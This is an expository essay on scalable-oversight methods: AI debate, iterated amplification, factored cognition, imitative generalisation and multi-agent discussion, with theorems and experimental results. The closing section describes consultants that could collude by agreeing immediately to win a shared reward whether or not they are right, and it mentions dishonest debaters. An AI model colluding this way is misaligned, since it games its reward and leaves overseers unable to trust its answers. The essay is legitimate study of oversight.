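Minimizing regret doesn't remove every problem. Lechner and colleagues describe another game where opposed debaters with the lowest possible worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

The game has one special question, e, and infinitely many numbered questions. On e, the judge always gives the correct verdict, whatever the debaters say, but the debaters don't know in advance whether that verdict is yes or no. On every numbered question the correct answer is no, and the debaters know this. But Alice has to choose between two arguments. One guarantees a verdict of no, and the other lets Bob get the judge to say yes. Which argument is safe varies unpredictably from one question to the next.

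Cooperating debaters answer "no" to every numbered question. They guess the first time they see the special question, then copy the judge's verdict whenever that question comes up again, so they make at most one mistake.

With an opponent, Alice also knows the answer to every numbered question, but she has to guess which argument is safe. If every round brings a new numbered question, she loses half of them on average, whatever her strategy, so her worst-case regret is at least T/2.

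The proof then uses a strange strategy for the special question. Each time the question appears, she picks yes or no at random, ignoring every verdict she has already seen. If it appears in all T rounds, she is wrong in half of them on average. The strategy still counts as optimal because its worst-case regret is T/2, and no strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

However, she could play just as well by this standard while learning from the verdicts.

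| Alice's strategy on the special question | Worst-case regret over all sequences | Wrong answers if only the special question appears |
|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | T/2 | T/2 on average |
| Guess once, then copy the verdict | T/2 | At most 1 |

Both strategies face the same opponent, so the difference in wrong answers comes from the worst-case criterion, not from opposition itself. Bob can't affect the verdict on the special question. His opposition matters only on the numbered questions, where it makes T/2 losses unavoidable. Under the worst-case criterion, Alice can then waste the same number of rounds on an easy question without it counting against her.

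The comparison also changes two things at once. The cooperating debaters have a partner instead of an opponent, and they have the better goal of minimising wrong answers instead of lost rounds. Lechner and colleagues' proof supports the claim that some opposed debaters who meet this particular standard fail to learn. That is narrower than their conclusion that opposition can make learning impossible where cooperation succeeds. Ordinary training would probably avoid the failure, since on the special question a debater always wins with the correct answer and loses with the wrong one.

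### How hard a judge is to learn

For cooperating debaters, the paper has a more general result. It assigns each set of possible judges a number called the debate learning dimension. This is the largest number of wrong answers that the worst questions and verdicts can force on the debaters, even when they choose their answers and arguments as well as possible. Several judges may fit all the verdicts, leaving the debaters unable to tell which of their answers were wrong, so the count uses whichever of these judges would make the most answers wrong.

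Lechner and colleagues prove that this number, d, is the best limit that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomising. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists.

One of their examples closely resembles a search for a winning argument. It has a single question and a list of 4d arguments. If the correct answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one argument persuades the judge to say yes, and either debater can use it.

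With 20 arguments, d is 5. Cooperating debaters can test two new arguments per round and finish in 10 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no while they search, they give five wrong answers. Cooperation doesn't help them guess where to look, so with a million arguments they might need 500,000 rounds and give 250,000 wrong answers.

Lechner and colleagues don't analyse opposed debaters in this game, but it is easy to see how they would behave. Only the debater who wants a "yes" would test new arguments, since a new argument could only hurt the other. Opposition would therefore lengthen the search from 10 rounds to 20, but wouldn't prevent it.

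### The cost of wrong verdicts

Learning becomes much harder if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the judge in the last game overlooks the winning argument the first k times someone uses it. The debaters then have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some games with dimension d, the number of wrong answers grows at least in proportion to k times d, whatever the debaters do.

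For example, with 20 arguments and 10 wrong verdicts, the debaters give on average at least about 50 wrong answers in the first 200 rounds. The judge is wrong in at most 5% of those rounds, while the debaters are wrong in about 25%.

In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, false answers do much less damage. Ten false answers cause about ten extra mistakes, plus a smaller number that depends on the problem's difficulty, and in the long run the learner's error rate approaches the share of false answers. A correct answer is informative whatever the learner did, whereas a verdict in this debate is informative only about the two arguments the debaters chose.

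In a second example, errors in the judge's verdicts can hide the truth completely. The correct answer is always the same, but on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Cooperating debaters can argue at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts. Three quarters of the verdicts are correct, so the debaters give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however long they play. If a third of the verdicts are replaced with wrong ones, only half of all verdicts are correct (three quarters of the remaining two thirds). The verdicts then contain no information about the correct answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

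Lechner and colleagues also give a method that keeps the average number of wrong answers below 16kd. It runs 4k copies of the learner and answers by majority vote. In each round, one copy chosen at random supplies the arguments and learns from the verdict, so a wrong verdict misleads only one copy. The developers would need to know in advance a limit on the number of wrong verdicts.

The search example assumes that the judge errs exactly where an error does the most harm. If the judge overlooked the winning argument at random 5% of the time, two tries would both fail only once in 400 cases. But human errors are often systematic. Someone who finds a sound argument unconvincing today will probably find it unconvincing tomorrow. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training and worry about systematic ones.

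### Binary answers and assumed cooperation

All these theorems concern questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Alice can always give the correct one, so the model can't represent a debater that never thinks of Hawaii. It does represent the search for arguments, because a debater with the correct answer may not know which argument will convince the judge.

The theorems also assume that the debaters cooperate, without showing how to train them to do so. The cooperating debaters aim to minimise wrong answers, but neither they nor the developers can count those without knowing the correct ones, so developers would need a different reward. Rewarding both debaters when the verdict matches Alice's answer, the obvious alternative, would produce the Bob who gives up in the two-argument game and lets Alice win with a wrong answer. The paper's optimal strategy avoids this by considering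 every possible judge and every possible future, which developers couldn't do with a neural network. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate is promising, but their theorems show only what ideal partners could achieve.

### Theorems that assume a perfect search

Two earlier papers on learning in debate, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025), treat debate as a game that two players repeat many times. The rewards for each pair of moves are fixed. A move can be a whole sentence or argument, so the number of possible moves, N, is enormous.

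In this work, regret has its more usual meaning, the extra reward a player would have earned by always using the single best move in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

No algorithm can try every sentence, so both papers give the players an oracle. The oracle looks at the opponent's past moves and returns the best reply out of all N in one step. Chen and colleagues explain that an oracle that always returns the exact best reply isn't enough, because regret can still grow to the order of √N for any efficient algorithm. If the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of

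√(T × log N)

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves and a million rounds, this comes to about 26,000, ignoring a constant factor, or less than 3% of the maximum reward per round. The square root of N would be more than 10¹⁵⁰. Chen and colleagues also added noise in small experiments with debating language models, and it improved the results in some scenarios.

Buzaglo and colleagues consider games in which a small, unknown set of r moves always earns more than all the others. They compare it to the set of grammatical sentences among all strings of words. Their algorithm starts with one arbitrary move, repeatedly asks the oracle for better replies, and adds these to its list. Every reply it adds belongs to the good set, because no move outside the set could be the best. They use a stricter measure called swap regret, which asks how much the player would have gained by replacing every use of one move with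 another. It grows on the order of

√(T × r³ × log r)

so it depends on the number of good moves and not on N.

These results show that an enormous number of possible arguments doesn't by itself prevent debaters from learning to play well. But the algorithm finds good moves only because the oracle has already searched every possible move. Lechner and colleagues also point out that, unlike in their own model, the debaters here never have to learn how the judge decides, and the theorems assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct.

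In practice, a language model would have to replace the oracle. If the model never suggests Hawaii, both players can settle on Bali and measure no regret, because they can only compare Bali with the destinations they know about.

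## How decomposition produces answers

Cooperative decomposition can help when a model would never generate "Hawaii" as an answer, because no model has to generate the whole answer, but someone has to know how to divide the question.

### Finding a route one link at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy tasks. In one, the model had to find the shortest route through a network of one-way links. A simplified version has five bus stops and these routes:

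- Home to Library
- Home to Market
- Library to Park
- Park to Station
- Market to Station

The question is how to get from Home to Station in the fewest stops. The person can look up single routes but never sees the whole map. She follows a fixed procedure.

1. Look for a direct bus. If there is one, the distance is one stop.
2. If there isn't, ask the model which stop to go to first.
3. Pick another stop with a direct bus from the starting point, at random.
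4. Ask the model how far each of these two stops is from the destination.
5. Keep the closer one and add one to its distance.

Training begins with questions the person can answer alone.

| Stage | Question | What the person does | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far is Station from Park, and from Market? | Looks up the direct buses | One stop from each |
| 2 | How far is Station from Library? | Sees that Library's only bus goes to Park, and asks the model how far Park is from Station | Two stops, through Park |
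| 3 | How far is Station from Home? | Hears "Library" from the model, draws Market at random, and learns that they are two stops and one stop from Station | Two stops, through Market |

At stage 3 the model had suggested Library. A random draw produced Market, which did better in the comparison, so the model learned a better route than it had proposed. In a debate between two copies of that model, both might have opened with Library, and neither would have had a reason to mention Market.

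The random draw works because there are few stops to draw from. The largest networks in the experiment had 64 points and 128 links, so the average point had two links leading out. For an open-ended question, random draws would rarely help, and the person or the model would have to think of the alternative.

The other four tasks used different procedures. The table shows how many times Christiano and colleagues had to use each procedure during training.

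| Task | How the procedure divides it | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a variable defined by other variables | Work out the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Apply a rule many times | Apply it half as many times, then do so again | 7,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of linked points | Move to a point nearer the labelled one and ask again | 20,000 |
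| Find the shortest route | Compare two first steps and keep the better one | 24,000 |

In all five cases, the answers were new to the model, but the researchers already knew how to solve the problem.

Even so, the model had to learn something the researchers hadn't written down. They say running their procedures directly would have been inefficient on every task, while the trained model answers in one go. Training uses the decomposition only to produce examples, and the model may solve the problem in a completely different way. So amplification can start with a slow procedure and produce a fast method that people don't know.

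Training a model to imitate a tree of people consulting each other works only where there is a faster way to reach the tree's answer. Harth points out that an unlimited tree could play perfect chess by examining every possible game. A model trained to imitate the tree couldn't, because it has to predict the result without examining all those games.

### Who has to find the subquestions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished between two versions of factored cognition in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about how to justify debate.

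**Strong factored cognition** holds that a person can either answer any question directly or divide it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly.

**Weak factored cognition** holds that every correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a person can check, though someone else may have to show her the tree. She can confirm each answer at the bottom of the tree. Higher up, she can confirm that an answer is right if the answers below it are right, and she never accepts a wrong answer when the ones below it are correct.

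Suppose the question is which two large primes multiply to give a particular 600-digit number. The correct answer has a simple tree, because a person can check it by multiplying the two factors and can split that multiplication into small steps. Weak factored cognition therefore holds for this question. But she has no practical way to find the factors. She could divide the possible factors into ranges and ask about each range, but there are about 10³⁰⁰ numbers to cover.

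With unlimited time, she could find the factors this way, or try every possible tree until one worked. Shah notes that the weak version might therefore imply the strong one, depending on how much computation one allows. For any realistic amount of computation, the two versions are very different.

Amplification needs strong factored cognition, because a person divides the questions during training. Debate needs only the weak version, but its debaters must be able to find the whole tree of subquestions. Harth gives the weaker requirement as a motive for debate, since a good way to divide a question may exist even if the person isn't clever enough to find it.

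If a model has learned an unusual way to divide a chemistry problem, it can use that division in a debate as long as the judge can follow it. In amplification, the unusual subquestions get asked only if the person thinks of them. This is the reverse of the simple view that debate is for checking and cooperation is for discovery.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that once the model is sophisticated enough, the person could ask it for useful subquestions rather than think of them all herself. But the model would have learned to suggest subquestions by imitating what she and earlier copies of the model came up with together. Its suggestions could improve from one round to the next, as its other answers do, but only if she and the copies could already find slightly better subquestions together than a single copy could.

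Neither method solves the factoring problem, since a debater has no practical way to find the factors either.

### Choosing the best of many options

The difference between the two methods is easiest to measure when there are N options and the person can compare only two at a time. In amplification, a knockout tournament like the one for holiday destinations has this many levels:

log₂ N

If she could compare ten options at once, it would be log₁₀ N. A debate needs two rounds however many options there are.

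| Number of options | Levels of amplification | Comparisons in the whole tree | Rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 2 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 2 |
| About 10⁴⁷⁰ (every sequence of 100 words) | About 1,560 | About 10⁴⁷⁰ | 2 |

The last column leaves out the debaters' own search, which could be as large as the whole amplification tree.

Amplification doesn't have to carry out the whole tree either. Once the model can pick the best of 512 options, a person can pick the best of 1,024 by asking it only two questions and making one comparison. Each stage of training doubles the number of options the model can handle, so 20 stages would cover about a million. But the model must learn to answer well about every smaller group along the way. Christiano and colleagues say the designer of a realistic system would have to choose a range of practice questions that includes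 these smaller groups.

If the model learns each stage properly, this slow process gives every option a chance to win, including ones the model would never have named. It only works if someone can list the options or divide them into groups. A person can divide bus stops or holiday destinations in half, but it is much harder to divide all possible scientific theories into two groups and ask for the best in each.

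Irving and colleagues concluded that debate can work even if people cannot come up with good enough subquestions, for example because too many might matter. They then described a way to give amplification the same advantage.

### An adversarial questioner

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three roles. An Answerer answers the question, a Questioner produces subquestions, and a Checker combines the replies into a final answer. In the usual version, all three learn by imitation, and the Questioner and Checker copy what a person would do.

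The proposed change is to train the Questioner against the Answerer, rewarding it for helping the Checker find inconsistencies. Suppose the task is to choose the best of a million bridge designs, and the Answerer names design 4,071. The Questioner asks whether design 88,210 is better. If the Answerer says yes, it has contradicted itself. If it says no, the Checker can compare the two designs. A good Questioner could therefore expose a poor choice in one step, without a tournament among all the designs.

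This removes debate's advantage in depth, because amplification no longer depends on what a human questioner can think of. But the Questioner now has to find design 88,210, just as Bob would in a debate. If it never considers that design, design 4,071 remains the answer. A full tournament would have compared the two designs or replaced them with better ones.

The change also adds an opponent to a method that people usually describe as cooperative. Irving and colleagues suggest a change in the other direction too, in which developers train debaters partly on human-written statements. This could supply ideas that neither debater would have produced at first, though only ideas that people already have.

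Debate and amplification still differ in some ways. For example, a model in debate learns from a single verdict on the whole game, while a model in amplification learns from each step. Irving and colleagues think developers could adjust these features too, and could choose separately whether the AI systems compete and whether a person or an AI system comes up with the subquestions.

### A million small steps

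When people already know a procedure, they can divide a task into extremely small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, but a simple rule determines each one.

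Suppose a model applies the rule correctly 99% of the time. On average, it makes its first mistake at about the hundredth move, so it has almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. If nine copies vote on every move and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million moves. The group then finishes the puzzle without a mistake about 99% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. Nine copies of one model will often make the same mistake, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Christiano and colleagues saw errors accumulate mildly in their toy tasks. The person's answers at each new level were slightly less accurate than the model's at the level below, because each answer depended on several others being right.

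A group of copies that makes a million correct moves has done something no single copy could, but it hasn't discovered how to solve the puzzle. The copies were given the rule, and voting only corrected mistakes in applying it. Voting would help less with a problem nobody knows how to solve, because if only one copy in a million thinks of the right approach, a majority vote will reject it.

### Trials with people

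Ought, a research organisation, set out to test whether groups of people could solve complicated problems when each person saw only a small part. In a project called Relay, Ought (2018) wanted to see how people would divide problems if the software didn't make them use questions and answers. *Factored Cognition* describes Relay as a test on programming puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code.

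In Relay, each participant worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes and left notes for the next. The puzzles had known solutions, but participants weren't told them and had to work out both the method and how to divide it. This makes it a closer test of discovery than the toy tasks.

The exercise seems to have gone badly. According to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who heard about it from a participant, people spent most of their time catching up on the notes and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. However, another participant recalled a puzzle about prime numbers that split well into parts. It clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

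In a later trial, Ought (2020) did the decomposition for the participants. The researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People who judged the main claim without a supporting argument did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of argument, groups of participants did better than chance, mainly because they could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

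The film-review trial tested something close to weak factored cognition, since someone else had already built the tree. Relay tested something closer to the strong version. The results suggest that people are better at checking a division than at finding one, as Shah's distinction would predict, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. People in Relay also had to pass a problem from one person to the next, which is harder than giving a helper a clear question and waiting for the reply.

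### Whether real problems come apart

Wentworth thinks Relay's failure was predictable from how organisations work. In his view, people are generally bad at dividing up difficult problems, and companies are slow and wasteful largely because coordination is hard, even when employees sincerely want to help.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the pair would, because the most important points depend on both kinds of knowledge and neither person knows which details the other needs to hear.

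The same difficulty arises in engineering. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software that reads its signal, or to find out that the customer never needed such a precise laser. A specialist who receives only the subquestion "How can we make this laser more stable?" will probably miss both solutions, because whoever wrote the subquestion ruled them out without realising it.

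Wentworth adds that amplification would have to divide nearly every part of a problem successfully, since one badly divided part could spoil the whole answer. He also worries that if thousands of people in a large tree each pass up the most convincing message from those below them, a persuasive falsehood may get further than a dull truth, even when everyone is honest.

His critics reply that, unlike employees, copies of a model trained for the same task don't compete for promotion or protect their departments. Much of economic theory traces the inefficiency of organisations to such conflicts of interest. Shah argues that developers could also work out a good set of rules for cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each new employee. The tree can be far larger than any company. If each copy asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification would imitate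 a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ members.

The appeal to size is the weakest of these replies. Wentworth observes that organisations usually get worse at coordination as they grow, and nobody has shown that this reverses at enormous sizes. Removing conflicts of interest is more promising, but it doesn't help the lawyer and the business owner, who already want the same contract but don't know what to ask.

Shah also disputes how much Relay shows. Before the experiment, he predicted that ten minutes would be too little for some of the puzzles, because explaining a partial solution takes so long. He would have been considerably more hopeful if each person had had 30 minutes. An AI system that reads the notes in a second might spend less time catching up.

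Christiano and colleagues concede that dividing an interesting problem and solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But their method only requires a group of copies of the model to do slightly better than one copy. The copies can work one after another if the problem doesn't allow them to work in parallel. The trained model also doesn't have to follow the division it learned from, so it may learn connections between the parts.

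This answer is reasonable for tasks where small improvements add up, but less convincing when the solution depends on one connection between the parts. If no group makes that connection, the groups' examples won't contain it, and the model can find it only by going beyond what it was trained to imitate.

### Dividing the evaluation instead

A person may be able to divide up the work of judging an answer even if they can't divide up the work of finding it. Recursive reward modelling uses decomposition for judging. For example, assistants help the user judge a fantasy novel, but they don't write any part of it.

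The same group of helpers could either produce an answer or evaluate one. To choose a bridge design by amplification, they would have to produce the design, for instance by working out the foundations, the span and the materials separately. Evaluating a design only requires them to estimate its cost and strength and look for faults, so they can give a high score to a design that nobody could have put together from separate parts.

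Reinforcement learning then has to find that design. It can reach ideas that a person couldn't reach by dividing the problem, but even a perfect evaluation helps little if the agent almost never produces a good design.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications of amplification, developers would learn a reward from the group's judgements and train the model to maximise it. Amplification would then divide up the work of evaluating answers, and the model would find those answers by trial and error, much as it does in debate.

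### Learning what no person knows

Some knowledge doesn't come from a chain of steps. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in an interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy or by adding up forces. One has tried many similar problems and found that energy usually works better. It has no other argument, and the only way to check the claim in a debate would be to go back through all those problems.

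Amplification has the same problem, since a person can't break down an intuition that came from millions of examples. Imitative generalisation, which Barnes and Christiano have both worked on, is a proposal for putting such knowledge into a form that people can assess. Developers search for a set of written instructions, called a hypothesis, that seems plausible to people and helps them make correct predictions.

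Barnes explains it with an example in which developers have some photographs of dogs labelled by breed and want to label others. The people helping them know what dogs are but nothing about breeds.

1. A search program proposes an instruction book for identifying breeds.
2. The people say how plausible the book seems before they see any evidence.
3. They use the book to label photographs whose breeds the developers already know.
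4. The program changes the book to improve its plausibility and the accuracy of the labels.
5. People use the best book to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the book z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is the plausibility people assign to the book at the start. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that someone using the book would give photograph xᵢ its correct label, yᵢ. Σ means adding this up over all the labelled photographs.

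The plausibility score is meant to catch errors that the labelled photographs can't reveal. Suppose every husky in them is standing in snow. A book containing the rule "If there is snow, it's a husky" would lead to the right label for all of those huskies, and so would one that describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. An ordinary neural network might learn either rule. People will find the second far more plausible, so it scores higher, and it will still work on a photograph of a husky on grass.

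The evidence can also persuade people of something they didn't expect. For example, two dog breeds might differ mainly in how their tails curl, while people start out thinking that ear shape is 100 times as likely as tail curl to be what distinguishes them. A book about ears gives the correct label a probability of 60% on each photograph, while one about tails gives it 90%. Each photograph multiplies the odds in favour of tails by 1.5, so after 12 photographs the book about tails is ahead. People have then learned a fact about dogs that none of them knew, and no one found it by dividing a question into parts.

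Debate or amplification would help people judge longer books. A hypothesis about physics or history might run to millions of words, so people would need AI systems to argue about whether particular passages were plausible. Debaters could also cite the finished book in later debates. The debater who favoured conservation of energy could point to the passage on when that method works, so nobody would have to go through the old problems again.

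Barnes was clear that nobody had a practical version. The program has to search an enormous space of possible books, and text is a poor medium for some kinds of knowledge. Writing down everything that AlphaFold has learned about proteins would be extremely inefficient, and people wouldn't understand the result. One possible remedy is for people to demonstrate how they would improve a book, so that a model could learn to search the same way.

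A second problem is that a book containing only the instruction "Copy the answers of this neural network" would fit the labelled photographs perfectly without explaining the answers. People could judge it implausible, but the search would still have to find another book that explains what the network has learned and predicts almost as well. Barnes suggested making the hypothesis a neural network with notes attached, so that people could see, for example, which part detects fur and which detects snow. This would require great progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

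A little more data can make up for a book's low initial plausibility. If people had initially thought the book about tails was a million times less likely, 34 more photographs would have been enough to offset that. But photographs support a book only if people can use it to improve their labels. If it relies on a concept they can't grasp, more data won't raise its score, even if the book is true.

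## Debaters who share a goal

AI systems can cooperate by each working on the whole problem, then comparing answers and talking until they agree. This lets them change their minds, whereas under the 2018 rules of debate a debater who switches answers loses.

### Resolving a disagreement

Jiang and colleagues developed a method of this kind called disagreement resolution. They adapted it from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two sides find the "crux", the point their disagreement depends on.

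1. Two AI models, the consultants, separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
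5. A weaker model, the judge, reads their final positions and chooses an answer.

One question came from a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The consultants had to pick the intermediate result that leads to the solution. GPT-4o chose 6, after a calculation that left out one of the sevens (3 × 7 + 3). Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Each then rated the other's argument as stronger, so they swapped answers. They swapped back on the second turn. On the third, GPT-4o returned to 3/7, while Claude pointed out the missing seven and kept 3/7, so they agreed on the correct answer. If Claude had kept 6 on the second turn, they would have agreed on the wrong answer and stopped.

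Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of difficult questions. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 academic disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers more than 100 subjects. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers kept the 620 cases where the two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only 19.6% of these correctly by themselves.

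The judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, in which the consultants had to defend their original answers for five rounds. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judge. The table averages the results for the two judges and compares them with the accuracy of the better consultant before any discussion.

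| Consultants | Questions | Better consultant alone | After debate | After disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | GPQA | 60% | 57% | 67% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | SuperGPQA | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | HLE | 64% | 40% | 38% |
| GLM and Kimi | GPQA | 65% | 58% | 76% |
| GLM and Kimi | SuperGPQA | 68% | 44% | 66% |
| GLM and Kimi | HLE | 61% | 37% | 61% |

Debate is a weak baseline here, because judges were right only about half the time after a debate, which is what they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two answers. Jiang and colleagues also showed judges five rounds of independent advice from each consultant, with no interaction, and the judges scored 57.0%. More than half of the 12.9-point advantage over debate disappears when the comparison is with this independent advice.

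Always trusting the better consultant would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the judges scored after disagreement resolution. The discussion clearly improved on the better consultant only for GPQA. But the judges didn't know which consultant was better, so the researchers repeated the test on a smaller sample in which each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations, and debate about 42%. This is better evidence for discussion, because always trusting the same consultant would have scored only about 50%.

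The result concerns verification, because the correct answer was on the printed list and one of the consultants had already chosen it. In the mathematical version of the method, a consultant may only keep its answer or take the other's, so if both start with wrong answers, they can't reach the right one. The models' instructions, however, allowed any option on the list. Jiang and colleagues note that two consultants who start out wrong could still end up right, but they left such cases out of the analysis and don't say how often this happens.

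They also assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. But debate's proponents designed it for models that might lie. The experiment also didn't train the models, so it couldn't test whether discussion would lead them to give better opening answers.

### The agreement trap

Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both consultants settle on a wrong answer. This happened often with GPT-4o and Claude on HLE. Claude had the right answer in 64% of those cases before the discussion, but the judges were right in only 38% afterwards, because Claude often gave up a correct answer.

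The judge offers little protection. The consultants reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607, although its instructions allowed it to overrule them. More than 200 of those shared answers were wrong. Leaving out these rare refusals, the judge's accuracy is roughly

P(both right) + P(still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the correct side of a remaining disagreement. If the consultants disagree in only 2% of cases, replacing a poor judge with a perfect one adds at most two percentage points. This may explain why stronger judges benefited less. For GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was 2.8 to 3.7 points ahead with stronger ones, which could make use of the arguments.

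Jiang and colleagues argue that discussion works when the consultants' confidence matches their accuracy. They measure this with a score for each consultant, the average squared difference between the consultant's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They prove that the consultants will agree on the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of their two final scores.

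The experiments counted high confidence as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%. A consultant that always said "medium" would have a β of 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.24 and 0.27 over all their moves, so their ratings were about as useful as saying "medium" every time. 1 − 8β is negative at those values, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Better confidence ratings might prevent some agreement traps, but the theorem doesn't explain why these models did as well as they did.

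Agreement was also an unreliable sign of accuracy in an experiment by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026). In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one model questioned another's answers on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and on HLE. Answers the questioner accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a person should accept an answer only after checks with a known chance of exposing a mistake. If a conference schedule has 20 requirements, checking one at random will catch a faulty schedule at least 5% of the time, however persuasive the model is. A faulty schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 independent random checks. Agreement between two models gives no comparable figure, because both may have made the same mistake. But the method works only if someone can check the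 requirements, and it doesn't help anyone write a better schedule.

### Discussion and voting

Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for discussions that have no winner. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which follows a framework that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023.

1. Several models answer a question and explain their reasoning.
2. Each model reads the others' responses and answers again.
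3. They repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Here a model can give any answer at step 2, including one that no model has suggested. This makes the procedure a better test of whether conversation produces new answers, but the procedure has to outperform a simple majority vote. If five models each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time before any model reads another's answer.

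*Debate or Vote* (2025) concludes that voting accounts for most of the improvement. It proves that, under its assumptions about how models revise their beliefs, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. For example, a probability of 40% might be equally likely to rise to 60% or fall to 20%, so the average is still 40%. The paper also reports experimental support for this pattern.

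This result is discouraging for discovery. A probability that behaves like a martingale can rise from p to 50% or more in at most a fraction 2p of discussions, however long they last. If a model starts with a one-in-a-million belief in the right answer, it will become at least 50% confident in no more than one discussion in 500,000. But the theorem doesn't cover every conversation. The paper also considers a more general model in which beliefs can improve or worsen on average. If one participant mentions a fact that reminds another of a better approach, the second could do much better than it would have alone.

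Experiments suggest that models are better at keeping a correct answer than at correcting a shared mistake. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied discussions of logic problems. Models that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, so success depended mainly on whether the group could overturn a wrong consensus. Models that started in the minority were also more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

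In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups that agreed after one round were right about 82% of the time, while groups that needed more rounds were right only 46.4% of the time. The longer discussions produced 61% of all the correct answers and 89% of all the wrong ones. Hard questions are more likely to cause disagreement, so this doesn't show that talking made the models less accurate. Larger groups weren't clearly more accurate. In two sets of results, groups of seven models scored 66% and 63%, compared with 67% and 66% for a basic group of three.

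A group can sometimes recover when everyone starts out wrong. *MAD-Fact* (2025) tested a system in which models with different roles, such as a scientist and a news writer, discuss whether statements in a long text are accurate. In one case, all three participants gave the wrong answer in the first round, and one changed to the right answer in the second. This is a single example, and if the only choices are "true" and "false", any model that abandons a wrong answer must choose the right one.

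Even on an open-ended question, a new answer in the second round might not come from the discussion. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem on any attempt. Three independent attempts include a correct answer 27% of the time, and nine include one 61% of the time. A three-round discussion produces nine answers, so researchers would need to compare it with nine separate attempts to show that the discussion helped. A correct answer that only one model has found can also lose the final vote.

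### The case against a shared reward

The models in these experiments cooperated because they were instructed to. To train models to cooperate, developers could reward both consultants when the judge accepts their shared answer. But GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted almost every shared answer, so the consultants could earn nearly the full reward by agreeing immediately, whether or not they were right.

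Irving and colleagues had this kind of collusion in mind when they rejected a reward for joint honesty. The theorem favouring cooperating learners doesn't answer their objection, because it assumes that the learners' goal is already to avoid wrong answers.

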